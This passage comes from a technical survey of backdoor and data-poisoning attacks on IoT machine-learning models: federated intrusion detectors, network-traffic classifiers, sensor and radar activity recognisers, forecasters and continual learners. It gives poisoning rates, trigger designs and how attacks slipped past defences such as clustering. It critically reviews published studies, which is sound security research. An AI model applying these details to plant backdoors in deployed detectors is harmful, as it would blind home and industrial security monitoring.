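This denominator leaves out the malicious data and everything from unaffected gateways, so the poisoned-data rate is higher than the malicious share of all training data. In the simulation, each gateway had roughly 3,000 benign packets, so a poisoned-data rate of 20% adds 600 malicious packets at each affected gateway. If 25 of 100 gateways are affected, 15,000 of the 315,000 packets are malicious, a poisoning rate of 4.8% by the more usual definition.

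The benign traffic came from 46 devices, 18 in a smart home and 28 in an office, and the malicious traffic came from five devices infected with Mirai. To measure how much malicious traffic could go undetected at the gateway, the researchers gradually added Mirai traffic to 7,688 windows from five types of device. On average, the detector flagged the traffic once the malicious share reached 36.7%. This is well below half, presumably because the model predicts each packet from the previous 20, so one malicious packet makes the next few normal ones look improbable too.

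The main test divided the traffic of a Netatmo device among 100 simulated gateways. With 20 gateways affected and a poisoned-data rate of 35%, the shared model accepted all the malware traffic as well as all the normal traffic. The attack fell short of full success only when 5% or fewer of the gateways were affected.

A model that never raised an alarm would also score 100% on both of these measures, so they don't show that the attack is selective, as a backdoor should be. To show that, the researchers would have to test whether the poisoned model still catches other kinds of malware. If it doesn't, an operator could expose the poisoning by replaying an old, unrelated attack.

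Nguyen and colleagues then added defences at the server, with 25 of the 100 gateways affected. The first was clustering, which sorts the local models into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller group. At a poisoned-data rate of 20% (4.8% of all training packets), clustering failed to separate out the poisoned models, and the attack reached 100% success after three rounds. At a rate of 30% (7% of all training packets), it filtered them out. Clustering would therefore probably have stopped the attack at the 35% rate used in the main test, which was also just below the level the gateways themselves would have detected.

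The second defence limits the size of each update and adds random noise to the combined model. Even at the highest noise level tested, the attack reached 100% success after four rounds at poisoned-data rates of 20% or more. The noise also lowered the share of normal traffic recognised as normal to 94.2%, so the model wrongly flagged about one normal sample in 17. DÏoT's main attraction was that it ran for a week without false alarms, and a household using this defence would lose some of that benefit without stopping the attack.

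These results leave an attacker a usable range of roughly 10% to 20%. But finding that range takes some knowledge of the defence, and a cautious attacker who guessed too low would get a weaker effect.

### Hiding a trigger in harmless traffic

Models that detect attacks in traffic rarely receive the packets themselves. A program called a feature extractor first turns the packets into statistics, such as their average size or the time between them, and the model trains on those. An attacker who wants a particular pattern in the statistics has to find packets that produce it, whereas an attacker poisoning images can paint a yellow square on an image and the model receives it directly.

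*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) explains why poisoning a traffic classifier is hard. The attacker can add traffic but cannot remove or change what other devices have already sent. The added traffic must also be possible on a real network, where protocols use certain ports and packets have a maximum length. One burst of packets changes several statistics at once, so the attacker can't set them one at a time. The paper's method identifies the statistics that matter most to the classifier, chooses values for them that would make a good trigger, and then looks for real connections that come close to those values.

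*Kitsune* (2018), which describes an anomaly detector for simple routers, provides a good example of how a few packets can shift a statistic. Its extractor computes 115 statistics for every packet and gives recent packets more weight than old ones. For the average packet size it keeps a weighted sum of sizes, S, and a weighted count of packets, w. When a packet of size x arrives t seconds after the previous one, the extractor updates both and divides:

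S becomes 2^(−λt)·S + x

w becomes 2^(−λt)·w + 1

average = S / w

The constant λ determines how quickly old packets lose weight. With λ = 1, their weight halves every second. Kitsune uses five values of λ at once to track the same traffic over both short and long periods.

In an invented example, a camera sends only 100-byte packets. In the λ = 1 memory, S is 1,000 and w is 10, so the average, S/w, is 100 bytes. The camera pauses for one second, and S and w fall to 500 and 5. Then three 500-byte packets arrive back to back, which raises S to 2,000, w to 8 and the average to 250 bytes. In the slowest memory, with λ = 0.01, S might be 100,000 and w 1,000, and the same three packets would raise the average only from 100 to about 101 bytes.

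Three packets can push the short-term average far above the long-term one, which seldom happens in ordinary camera traffic. A model can learn that pattern as a trigger even though nobody has altered the feature extractor.

*PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) describes an attack built on this effect. (PCAP is a common file format for recorded packets.) The attacker inserts bursts of extra packets, which act as the trigger, into recordings of a device's harmless traffic that the victim then uses for training. This is a clean-label attack, because every altered recording is still correctly labelled "harmless". The victim's attack examples come from a trusted source and contain no trigger. The detector learns to associate the bursts with harmless traffic, and the attacker later adds similar bursts to real attack traffic so that the detector classifies it as harmless.

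Chathoth and Lee tested the attack on recordings from an industrial pump system and from a set of nine IoT devices. Unless they state otherwise, only one device supplied the poisoned traffic. For comparison, they measured how many labels an attacker without a trigger would have to flip before the detector missed every attack. These are some of their results:

| Attack to be hidden | Success rate with 2% of training data poisoned | Labels to flip for 100% success |
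|---|---|---|
| ICMP flooding | 97% | 35% |
| TCP SYN flooding | 82% | 45% |
| Fuzzing | 92% | 15% |
| Wiretapping | 95% | 35% |
| Mirai | 39% | 80% |

ICMP flooding overwhelms a target with network test messages, and TCP SYN flooding overwhelms it with connection requests. Fuzzing sends a device unusual inputs to find flaws.

The 2% and 35% figures can't be compared directly, because one column gives the success rate at a fixed share of poisoned data and the other gives the share needed for complete success. Getting 97% of the flooding traffic past the detector may take far fewer flipped labels, and the table does not show how much poisoned traffic the trigger would need for 100%. Flipping a third of the labels also makes the detector miss flooding in general, which any test on clean data would reveal, whereas the trigger attack barely affects performance on clean data. In one experiment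 on fuzzing, with 10% of the training data poisoned, every model still reached at least 99% accuracy on traffic without the trigger. A fairer comparison would have used a trigger combined with flipped labels, as in BadNets.

The Mirai result matters most for connected homes, and it is the attack's weakest in the table. The attack hid only 39% of the Mirai traffic, even though Chathoth and Lee used packets from all the addresses in the recording. They suspect that the dataset was too small and spread over too many devices, each of which supplied few packets to poison. Sending the trigger packets closer together improved the attack, which fits the arithmetic above, because the first packet's effect has faded less by the time the last one arrives. Still, the weak result suggests that the attack works less well on devices that send little traffic, as many sensors do.

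Chathoth and Lee also tested whether activation clustering, which groups inputs by the activity they cause inside the network, would expose the backdoor. When they split everything the model had classified as harmless into two groups, the disguised attacks were spread over both instead of being separated from the real harmless traffic. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for better-separated groups, was 0.62 for two groups, 0.73 for three and 0.72 for four.

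The defence failed, perhaps because harmless traffic from different devices falls into several kinds and the method sorted the traffic by those kinds. Chathoth and Lee tested no other method for finding the backdoor, so their result doesn't show that the trigger is hard to find in general.

The amount of data a trigger attack needs varies widely between studies. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by altering as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one example in 100,000. In their test on brute-force attacks (repeated attempts to guess a password), the success rate was 28% at 0.001%, 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%. Severi and colleagues describe their attack as effective from 0.1%, and Chathoth and Lee mostly report results at 2%.

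The figures probably differ mainly because the studies let the attacker do different things, although the datasets and models differ too. Spelter and colleagues write new values directly into the table of statistics. They can change a connection's total duration without changing anything else, which no real packet could do. Severi and colleagues allow only traffic that could exist. Chathoth and Lee usually confine the attacker to one device as well. The larger figures are more relevant to an operator with a hijacked camera on the network. The 0.001% figure applies to an attacker who can edit the training file, and that attacker could probably do more damage in other ways.

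The studies also disagree on which statistics are most vulnerable. Spelter and colleagues got the best results with timing, such as the total time between packets, and weaker results with packets per second. Chathoth and Lee got the best results with packet size statistics. Their trigger packets all have the same length, so they affect those statistics in a particularly regular way. If a defender stopped using one group of features, the attacker would probably switch to another.

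### From recorded traffic to real homes

Nguyen and colleagues affected a quarter of the gateways in their defence tests. If 10,000 homes share a model for one type of camera, an attacker would need to hijack a camera of that type in 2,500 of them to match that proportion. Someone who breaks into homes one at a time is unlikely to reach that many. A backdoor in the camera's original firmware could reach most of the homes, and clustering would then discard the unpoisoned models because they would be the smaller group. The researchers exclude this case by assuming that the attacker affects fewer than half of the gateways.

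All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows a good deal about the detector. Nguyen and colleagues assume full knowledge of how DÏoT works. Chathoth and Lee's attacker knows which features the model uses but not what type of model it is. In the study by Severi and colleagues, the attacker can query the classifier and has a small sample of similar data, though the researchers also tried methods that need no queries. An attacker could realistically get this kind of knowledge, because the designs of DÏoT and Kitsune are public and anyone can buy a commercial gateway and take it apart. Keeping the features secret would slow an attacker down, but a company that sells the same gateway to thousands of households shouldn't count on it.

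The age of the data is a bigger problem. DÏoT's traffic recordings date from 2018 or earlier, and Spelter and colleagues used a 2018 dataset that does not come from IoT devices. Chathoth and Lee's recordings are about as old. Mirai's scanning and flooding stand out, but a TV box that serves as a proxy, as in the botnets of 2025 and 2026, produces traffic that looks much more like normal use. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Chathoth and Lee tested whether poisoning can hide a proxy. Hiding one might take less poisoned data, since its traffic is less unusual to begin with. The detector might also miss the proxy without any poisoning, in which case the attacker would have no reason to poison it.

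All of these experiments used recorded traffic, and Wulnye and colleagues call for large-scale tests on live IoT networks. Chathoth and Lee's attack probably looks easier than it is, because they could insert each extra packet exactly where they wanted in the recording and add the replies too. On a live network, a device would have to send those replies, and Wi-Fi delays would disturb the spacing of the packets in the burst, and that spacing evidently affects whether the trigger works.

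The simulated attack on DÏoT may instead understate the threat. Nguyen and colleagues divided one device type's recorded traffic among all 100 gateways, so the honest gateways trained on similar data and produced similar models. Real households use their devices in different ways, so their honest models would differ more and a poisoned one would stand out less. This fits Lavaur and colleagues' finding that label flipping is hard to counter when participants have uneven data. In real homes, clustering might therefore miss doses above the 20% that got past it in the simulation.

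## Hidden triggers in sensor readings

Fitness watches, radar motion detectors and roadside traffic counters all produce streams of measurements, and an attacker can hide a trigger in those measurements. In network traffic, the attacker has to find packets that produce the right statistics, but someone who controls a sensor can change the numbers directly. Sometimes an attacker can create the trigger pattern in front of the sensor and have it recorded without changing any numbers.

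### How sensor streams differ from images

A model usually receives sensor readings in windows, short stretches of time with several channels side by side. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, argue that a trigger is harder to hide in a time series than in an image because the attacker has fewer values to work with. For example, Chathoth and Lee (2024), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, attacked models of human movement, one of which takes 128 time steps from nine accelerometer and gyroscope channels. At 50 readings a second, this window lasts 2.56 seconds and contains 1,152 numbers, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000.

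A trigger can also be a particular sequence or a delay between two events. Because windows often overlap, one altered stretch of data may appear in many training examples. Readings vary naturally, even from one footstep to the next, so a small change can pass as normal, but the same variation can drown it out.

The channels are also linked. When someone turns a phone, the gyroscope registers the rotation and the accelerometer registers the new direction of gravity. A trigger that looked like a turn on one sensor but not the other would stand out to anyone who compared the readings.

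### Fixed, frequency-based and input-dependent triggers

Suppose that a wrist sensor records walking as x(t) = sin(2π·2t), a smooth wave that repeats twice a second. The attacker wants the model to classify walking as sitting whenever the trigger is present. These are three simple possibilities, with invented numbers:

| Trigger | Added to x(t) | Effect on the wave |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A triangular bump 0.3 high in the first 0.2 seconds | The same bump in every window |
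| Frequency-based | 0.1·sin(2π·10t) | A faint ripple, ten times a second, throughout the window |
| Input-dependent | −0.1·x(t) | Every peak shrinks by a tenth |

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds one of these triggers to some training windows and labels them "sitting". A defender who averages many poisoned windows might spot the fixed bump, because the movements partly cancel out and the bump does not. The input-dependent trigger has no constant shape, since it grows and shrinks with the movement. The ripple has only a hundredth of the wave's power, but it would show up as an extra peak in a plot of the signal's frequencies.

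According to *BadTime* (2025), the attack that introduced backdoors to pre-trained time-series classifiers used triangular waves as fixed triggers. Such simple designs often work poorly. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a trigger that replaced a segment of each poisoned example with random noise. On the UWave dataset, this trigger had an average success rate of only 44.8% and reduced clean accuracy by 18.1%. Triggers computed separately for each example had a success rate of 62.0% on the same data.

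Huang and colleagues think the older triggers failed because they used the wrong frequencies. To measure a model's sensitivity to each frequency, they added a wave of that frequency to every example and recorded how much the model's error rose. Recurrent networks, like the one in DÏoT, were most sensitive to slow waves. Convolutional networks, which look for short local patterns, and attention-based networks were more sensitive to medium and fast ones. Their attack, FreqBack, concentrates the trigger at the frequencies to which the model is sensitive. It achieved average success rates above 90% across five models and eight datasets, and reduced accuracy on clean data by less than 3%.

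The older attacks may be somewhat stronger than they appear here. Jiang and colleagues had reported a high success rate for their generated triggers, but when Huang and colleagues tested the method with randomly chosen target labels, its success rate averaged below 50% on all but one dataset. Differences in set-up could explain much of that gap.

FreqBack also works only if the attacker controls the whole training process, as a company that sells trained models does. An attacker who has only hijacked a watch can't adjust the trigger to a model that someone else is training. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for the original training data by generating a substitute from an unrelated dataset, but the attacker still has to retrain the model.

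### Forecasting models

An attacker who hijacks a sensor can poison a forecasting model more easily than a classifier. A classifier's training labels usually come from somewhere other than the sensor, but a forecaster learns to predict later readings from earlier ones, so the later readings serve as its labels. The attacker can therefore supply both the trigger and the false readings that the model learns to predict from it.

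*TimeGuard* (2026) identifies BackTime (Lin et al., 2024) as the first backdoor attack on forecasting models. BackTime uses a neural network to design triggers and places a pattern of the attacker's choice directly after each one. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes a variant in which the false pattern can appear after a delay. *BadTime* extends the attack from 12-step to 720-step forecasts, but the attacker must control the training process. *Mind the Intention* (2026), which concerns attacks on the operation of electricity networks, criticises BackTime and BadTime for aiming only at forecast errors. A large error is of little use to an attacker if it doesn't change the network operator's decision.

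*The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four forecasting attacks on recorded traffic, weather and electricity data. By default, BackTime's attacker alters 30% of the channels, with alterations starting at 3% of the time steps. The 3% figure understates how much of the training data is affected. If the model uses 12 readings to predict the next 12, a run of four altered readings overlaps 12 + 12 + 4 − 1 = 27 training windows. If the runs were evenly spaced, starting about 33 steps apart, roughly four in five windows would contain altered data.

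The researchers measured the backdoor's effect by subtracting the success rate without the trigger from the success rate with it. BackTime averaged 0.644, where 1 would be a perfect backdoor.

These attacks have a weakness that follows from how forecasters learn. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of what followed similar histories. Obioma and colleagues prove that, for an ideal model of this kind,

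forecast with trigger − natural forecast = average alteration after the trigger

Suppose traffic would normally continue at 60 km/h, but the attacker inserts false readings of 30, 40 and 50 km/h after the first, second and third appearances of the trigger respectively. The model learns to forecast the average, 40 km/h. The attacker can vary the false readings, but if they average 60 km/h, there is no backdoor. The poisoned stretches must therefore have something in common, which a defender can look for.

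Their defence, SafeTime, searches the training data for patterns that recur more than the time of day can explain. It then replaces the suspect readings with estimates from other channels before training. This cut BackTime's average effect from 0.644 to 0.013. Even when the attacker could test each candidate attack against the whole defence beforehand, SafeTime detected 351 of the 352 altered channels. Earlier defences did worse, partly because a defence that judges whole windows can miss a trigger in only a few channels.

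SafeTime assumes that the attacker controls a minority of the channels and that the altered readings can be predicted from the other channels. In the weather data, 4 of the 21 channels were hard to predict from the rest. A factory backdoor could break the first assumption if most of the sensors came from one manufacturer.

### An attack on motion-sensor models

Chathoth and Lee targeted cloud services that analyse movement. One type of model compares two recordings of a person's gait (way of walking) to decide whether they belong to the same person. Others recognise activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. The attacker intercepts the readings on their way to the service and adds a small change δ, which a separate neural network, the generator, computes for each window. The generator trains to minimise a loss with two parts:

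L = L_B(y*, y′) + λ·‖δ‖²

Here y′ is the service's answer to the altered window and y* is the answer the attacker wants. L_B is large when the two disagree, ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. In an invented example, a large change has L_B = 0.1 and ‖δ‖² = 4, while a small one has L_B = 0.5 and ‖δ‖² = 1. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.5 and 0.6, so the generator favours the large change, which has the lower total. Raising λ to 0.2 makes the totals 0.9 and 0.7, so the generator favours the small change instead.

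Chathoth and Lee first let the generator learn from the classifier's own training data. They then gave it separate data, between 70% and 10% of the whole dataset:

| Dataset | Success rate | Average change | Success with separate data (70% to 10%) | Average change with separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.81 to 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| MotionSense | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.98 to 0.95 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
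| UCI HAR | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.98 to 0.96 | 0.56 to 0.74 |

The drop on the gait data is probably the more realistic guide for identifying people, because individuals walk so differently. Even the 0.81 may overstate how well the attack works. The researchers always kept 20% of the data for testing, so when the generator had 70%, the classifier had only 10% to learn from and may have been easier to fool.

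The attack's success rate hardly fell on the two activity datasets, but its changes to the readings became at least six times as large. Random noise with an average change of 0.5 had a success rate of 0.67 on UCI HAR, so some of the attack's success there may come simply from disrupting the readings.

Chathoth and Lee call the attack "black-box", meaning that the attacker sees only the service's answers. But their published algorithm trains the generator by gradient descent on a loss that depends on those answers, which normally requires the classifier's gradients. A service that returns only a label does not reveal them. An attacker could estimate the gradients with many queries or train a copy of the classifier, but either would take extra work and might reduce the success rate.

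They also call it a backdoor attack, but by the usual definition it is evasion. The classifier was trained on clean data, without any influence from the attacker, so it contains no planted behaviour. The generator learns to exploit the weaknesses of a normally trained network. This also affects the comparison with simpler triggers. Adding or subtracting a fixed value of 1 had a success rate of only 0.39 on the gait data, but the classifier had never learned to respond to that pattern, as it would have in a real backdoor attack.

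Chathoth and Lee tried pruning and activation clustering, which both look for traces of a backdoor in the model. Neither helped, and on UCI HAR the attack's success rate was 0.98 before and after pruning. This is expected, because the attack leaves no backdoor to remove, so the result is not evidence that these methods fail against real backdoors in sensor models. Checking the training data would not help against this attack either. Nor would retraining on trusted data, because the new model would probably have similar weaknesses.

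Adversarial training is a more suitable defence, since it trains the classifier to label altered inputs correctly. After training on the generator's output, the gait classifier classified 94.12% of the altered data correctly. The researchers then retrained the generator against the improved classifier, and the generator's success rate recovered to 0.87, close to the original 0.91. They tested a single round on one dataset, so further rounds might help more. The attacker has to query the service again after each update, so limiting queries could also slow the attack.

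An attacker who can rewrite a watch's readings may find it easier to replace them with an old recording of the desired activity, which requires no generator. The subtler attack is useful mainly when the attacker has no suitable recording, or when another check would detect that the original movement had disappeared.

*CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih, 2026) describes an attack on motion-sensor models that does involve training. Real recordings of some groups, such as older people, are scarce, so developers may add synthetic ones from a generative model. The attackers manipulate that generative model so that its output plants a backdoor in the activity classifier.

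When 10% of the samples were backdoored, the attack's average success rate on one dataset rose from 60% to 90% as the number of examples per activity grew from 5 to 20. The F1 score on clean data fell by 2 to 6 percentage points across three datasets. Checking where the training data came from could help against this attack, because the poisoned examples exist before the model is trained.

### Triggers in the physical world

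With a physical trigger, an attacker does not need to control the device during the attack. Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, tested one on a radar system that recognises six hand movements. The system turns each movement into 32 frames, each a heat map of where the radar's signal is reflected. The trigger is a square of aluminium sheet, two or four inches wide, taped to the attacker's body. The attacker is one of several people who contribute training data, and submits recordings of one movement labelled as another.

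The researchers poisoned each of these recordings by replacing 8 of its 32 frames with frames that included the reflector. They chose the frames that contributed most to the model's output and used a radar simulator to find the best place on the body for the reflector. The unpoisoned training data came from a hallway, and they carried out the attack in a classroom. The attack succeeded 84% of the time. The rate fell to 66% with a poorly placed reflector, 57% when they poisoned the first eight frames instead of the best eight, and 48% with both disadvantages. Hiding the reflector under clothing made little difference (82%), because radar passes through fabric.

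The attack succeeded more often when the two movements were similar. It passed off a push as a pull more than 80% of the time, while the success rates for two less similar pairs were above 60% and 70%. The best-trained model responded to the trigger at every angle tested, including angles missing from the training data, but the trigger sometimes failed at certain distances.

These results used an "injection rate" of 0.4, but the paper does not define the denominator. If the rate means 40% of the recordings of one movement, the poisoned recordings make up about 7% of a training set with six equally common movements. If it means 40% of all the data, a single contributor could hardly supply that much.

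The poisoned models classified about 90% to 95% of clean examples correctly, compared with 99.42% for the original system. If the two test sets are comparable, an operator who also had an unpoisoned model would notice the difference. Bi and colleagues don't report how often an unpoisoned model makes the same mistakes when the person wears a reflector, so it's unclear how much of the 84% is due to the backdoor.

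Attackers can also hide triggers in sound. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) backdoored models that recognise spoken words by adding a 21 kHz tone, too high for people to hear, to audio files. The attack reached success rates of almost 100% with less than 1% of the training data poisoned.

They then played the tone to a smartphone running a backdoored model. The attack worked only in silence, because speech drowned out the tone. When a laptop played it, the success rate was high only with the phone right next to the laptop. Home cinema speakers kept the rate above 80% at up to a metre. An attacker could bring a more powerful speaker, but the test shows that an attack with nearly perfect digital results can be much less reliable in an ordinary room.

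Other audio triggers are harder to filter out. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reviews attacks that use birdsong, the acoustics of a particular room or a particular person's voice. Software that isolates speech can remove birdsong, but it can't remove the speaker's voice without removing the speech.

Radio sensing is vulnerable to similar interference. Some systems detect movement from the way bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) describes ways to manipulate these measurements over the air without interrupting normal communication. Most of these attacks are evasion attacks, but a backdoor could use the same kind of signal as its trigger.

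### Whether digital triggers survive real sensing

How likely a digital trigger is to work depends on where the attacker inserts it. Filtering and sampling can't distort a trigger that malware adds to the final window just before it reaches the model, but a trigger inserted earlier has to survive all the processing that follows.

Resampling is a simple case. Suppose a watch takes 50 readings a second and the service keeps 25. A stream of 25 readings a second can represent only frequencies below 12.5 Hz, so the service should filter out higher frequencies before it drops any readings. The filter would keep the 10 Hz ripple from the earlier example but remove a 20 Hz ripple. Without the filter, the 20 Hz ripple would turn into a 5 Hz one. The model could still learn the 5 Hz ripple if the training data had been resampled the same way, but a trigger designed for the original rate would probably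 fail.

Speech recognition systems commonly sample sound 16,000 times a second, which captures nothing above 8 kHz and so misses an ultrasonic trigger. Koffas and colleagues had to convert their dataset to 44,100 samples a second before they could add the ultrasonic tone, and they acknowledge that a filter that removes high frequencies could stop the attack.

Filtering should weaken some of Huang and colleagues' triggers more than others. Smoothing, a common way to reduce sensor noise, removes fast changes, and convolutional networks were especially sensitive to medium and fast changes. A slow trigger would survive smoothing better but might have less effect on such a network. Similarly, for images, *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* notes that compression and filtering can defeat existing frequency-based triggers, and proposes low-frequency triggers as more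 robust.

Timing is harder to control on a live sensor than in a recorded file. To place a bump in the first 0.2 seconds of a window, the attacker must know when the window starts. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that fixed triggers for image recognition work much less well when their position or appearance differs from training. A bump at the wrong moment may fail in the same way. Timing matters less for the ripple, which runs through the whole window.

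Input-dependent triggers are the hardest to reproduce physically. The generator in Chathoth and Lee's attack needs a complete window of sensor data, which is 2.56 seconds long in UCI HAR, before it can compute the change. Malware on a phone could hold the data back that long, but someone shaking the phone would learn the right pattern only after the sensor had recorded the movement they were supposed to alter.

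## Backdoors in models that keep learning after deployment

A trigger that remains intact when the sensor records it may stop working after the model's next update. Some updates adapt the model to changed inputs without changing its task, for instance when a pump's bearings wear or a fitness watch gets a new owner who walks differently. Others add a new class, such as a type of fault that had never occurred.

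### Why new training might erase a backdoor

Continual learning tries to keep a model from forgetting what it learned earlier, but this forgetting can also remove a backdoor. Clean new data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it doesn't maintain the trigger's effect and can gradually change the weights that produce it.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, measured how long backdoors last in image classifiers. They poisoned 10% of the data once, either in the original training set or in the first update, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on clean images, for 15 updates in all. To imitate drift, they rotated handwritten digits or shifted the colours of photographs a little further with each update. Without updates, accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs. With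 updates, accuracy held steady and the success rates of all three attacks they tried declined.

Stronger drift erased the backdoors faster. Backdoors from the original training usually outlasted those planted in an update, and conspicuous triggers outlasted subtle ones. Raising the poisoning rate helped the attacker only up to a point, after which the backdoor disappeared sooner.

That last result doesn't fit the researchers' own theory. They analysed an idealised model whose loss (the error that training minimises) has a single lowest point. They proved that fine-tuning on clean data brings such a model within a distance ε of the honest one. If the clean and poisoned losses have the same minimum curvature σ, the number of training steps in their theorem simplifies to

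steps = α·γ / (ε·σ)

where α is the poisoning rate and γ is the maximum curvature of the poisoned loss. Doubling the poisoning rate should therefore double the work of erasing the backdoor. Deep networks have far more complicated losses, so the formula is a poor guide to how long a real backdoor will last.

The operator can speed up the forgetting by changing the learning rate (the size of each training step). Li, Bhagoji and colleagues tried a schedule that raises the rate steeply and then lowers it. One update with this schedule removed the backdoor in most cases, and accuracy after 15 updates was still 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs. A constantly high learning rate also removed the backdoors, but it cut accuracy on the photographs to 60%.

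These models had no protection against forgetting, and the attacker poisoned them only once. Continual learning adds such protection, which can also preserve the backdoor.

### Replay repeats the poisoned examples

With a replay buffer, each update trains on the new data D and the stored examples M together:

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over D and M

Here ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(x) is from the label y. If M contains a triggered example with the attacker's label, every update trains the backdoor again.

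In an invented example, a gateway first trains on 10,000 windows of traffic, of which 200 are poisoned. The attacker then leaves. The gateway keeps a buffer of 500 windows, always a random sample of everything it has seen. Each month it trains on 10,000 new, clean windows and 10,000 replayed from the buffer, so it uses each stored window 20 times.

| Update | Poisoned windows expected in the buffer | Times training repeats them | Share of that update's training |
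|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 1% |
| 2 | 5 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 67 | 0.33% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 50 | 0.25% |

Over four months, the model trains on poisoned windows another 417 times, although the attacker has sent nothing new. The poisoned share falls as clean data displaces the old, reaching 0.1% at the tenth update. If the buffer permanently reserved its space for the first month's data, the share would stay at 1%. An intruder on the gateway could raise it by writing poisoned windows straight into the buffer.

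Poisoning 0.1% of one task's training data can be enough to plant a backdoor in some settings. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked 11 continual-learning methods by poisoning data alone. Their main test was a series of ten digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They measured how far the trigger lowered accuracy, whichever wrong answers the model gave. With 0.1% of the first task's data poisoned, or about 60 images, one method's average accuracy on triggered images was 14.48%, roughly 80 percentage points lower than without the attack.

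Some methods replace the buffer with a generator, a second model that produces imitations of old data. Zhong and colleagues poisoned only images of the digits 0 and 1, yet the generator later added the trigger to 2s and 3s. In the ten-task test with this method, poisoning 5% of the first task cut accuracy on triggered images to nearly zero in every later task, while poisoning the last task lowered accuracy on the earlier ones by only about 30%. An attacker who arrives late can target an old task more directly. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) describes hiding triggered examples of the old task, perhaps 1%, in the training data for an unrelated new one.

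Frequent updates also give the attacker more attempts. If each of ten updates has an independent 30% chance of being poisoned, the chance that at least one is poisoned is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Zhong and colleagues poisoned three of the ten tasks at a rate of 1% each, with a different fragment of the trigger in each task, and the complete trigger still worked afterwards. Checking each batch for the complete trigger would have missed the attack.

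The attacks were weaker on colour photographs. The researchers suspect that models trained with current methods forget so much on these harder tasks that they forget the backdoor too. If so, a device model that forgets less will also be easier to attack.

### Penalties protect the backdoor's weights

Other methods store no old data and instead discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The best known, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

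L = L_new + (λ/2)·Σ Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the loss on the new data, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the update and Fᵢ is its importance, estimated from how strongly the old task's loss responds to it. The constant λ sets the strength of the protection.

Suppose new data pulls a weight θ from 1 towards 0, with L_new = θ²/2 and λ = 1. The total loss is lowest at θ = F/(1 + F), where F is the weight's importance. A weight with importance 9 falls only to 0.9, while one with importance 0.25 falls to 0.2.

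The formula protects weights that matter for the trigger as well as those that matter for recognising pump faults. A backdoor's weights can get a high importance score because the data used to estimate importance included poisoned examples, or because the same weights also serve the legitimate task. The 14.48% result came from this method, but Zhong and colleagues did not run the same attack on a model without the penalty, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty helped the backdoor survive.

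A third approach gives each task its own subset of neurons. In the same study, the method using this approach largely kept the backdoor from spreading when the model received a task label with each input. A smart-home gateway whose data drifts gradually has no clear boundaries between tasks.

### Contrastive learning keeps triggered inputs near the target

Contrastive learning trains a network to turn each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs get similar embeddings. It suits device data because much of it works without labels. For one input, compared with one example it should resemble and one it should not, a common form of the loss is

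ℓ = −log[ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₋/τ)) ]

where s₊ and s₋ are the input's similarities to the two examples and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences.

Suppose the attacker has labelled a triggered window of malware traffic "normal". After the poisoning, the window's similarity is 0.9 to a normal window and 0.1 to an attack window, so with τ = 0.5 the loss is 0.18. If later training changed these similarities to 0.4 and 0.6, the loss would rise to 0.91, and the next replay of the triggered window would pull it back towards normal windows.

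Contrastive continual learning, as Alfous and Kuniyilh set it out, combines this with replay and a further term:

L = L_contrastive(D and M) + λ·L_distill

The loss term L_distill penalises changes to the relations between embeddings that the earlier model learned, so it could also keep triggered inputs near the target class. Replacing the final layer, which turns embeddings into predictions, might not help, because the model would still embed triggered inputs among normal ones.

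Alfous and Kuniyilh rate contrastive continual learning as riskier than ordinary continual learning on all four of their criteria. They rate its amplification by replay as "strong" and its vulnerability in federated systems as "very high". They base these ratings on argument, since the paper contains no experiments.

The closest available measurement gives the ratings little support. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that uses a contrastive-style loss to pull triggered images towards the target class. Against five standard continual-learning methods on a set of small photographs, the attack's success rate ranged from 11% to 34%. Plain BadNets poisoning had success rates of 13% to 52% and did much better against two of the five methods. But only the attacker used a contrastive-style loss, not the models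 under attack. Testing the ratings would require putting the same backdoor in two models, one with contrastive learning and one without, and tracking it through the same updates.

### Backdoors designed to survive updates

The main evidence that a backdoor can last comes from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* by Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024; USENIX Security 2025). They first showed that ordinary backdoors fade. In one example, three existing attacks made a network classify a dog as a cat, but the network recognised the dog again after two or three further tasks.

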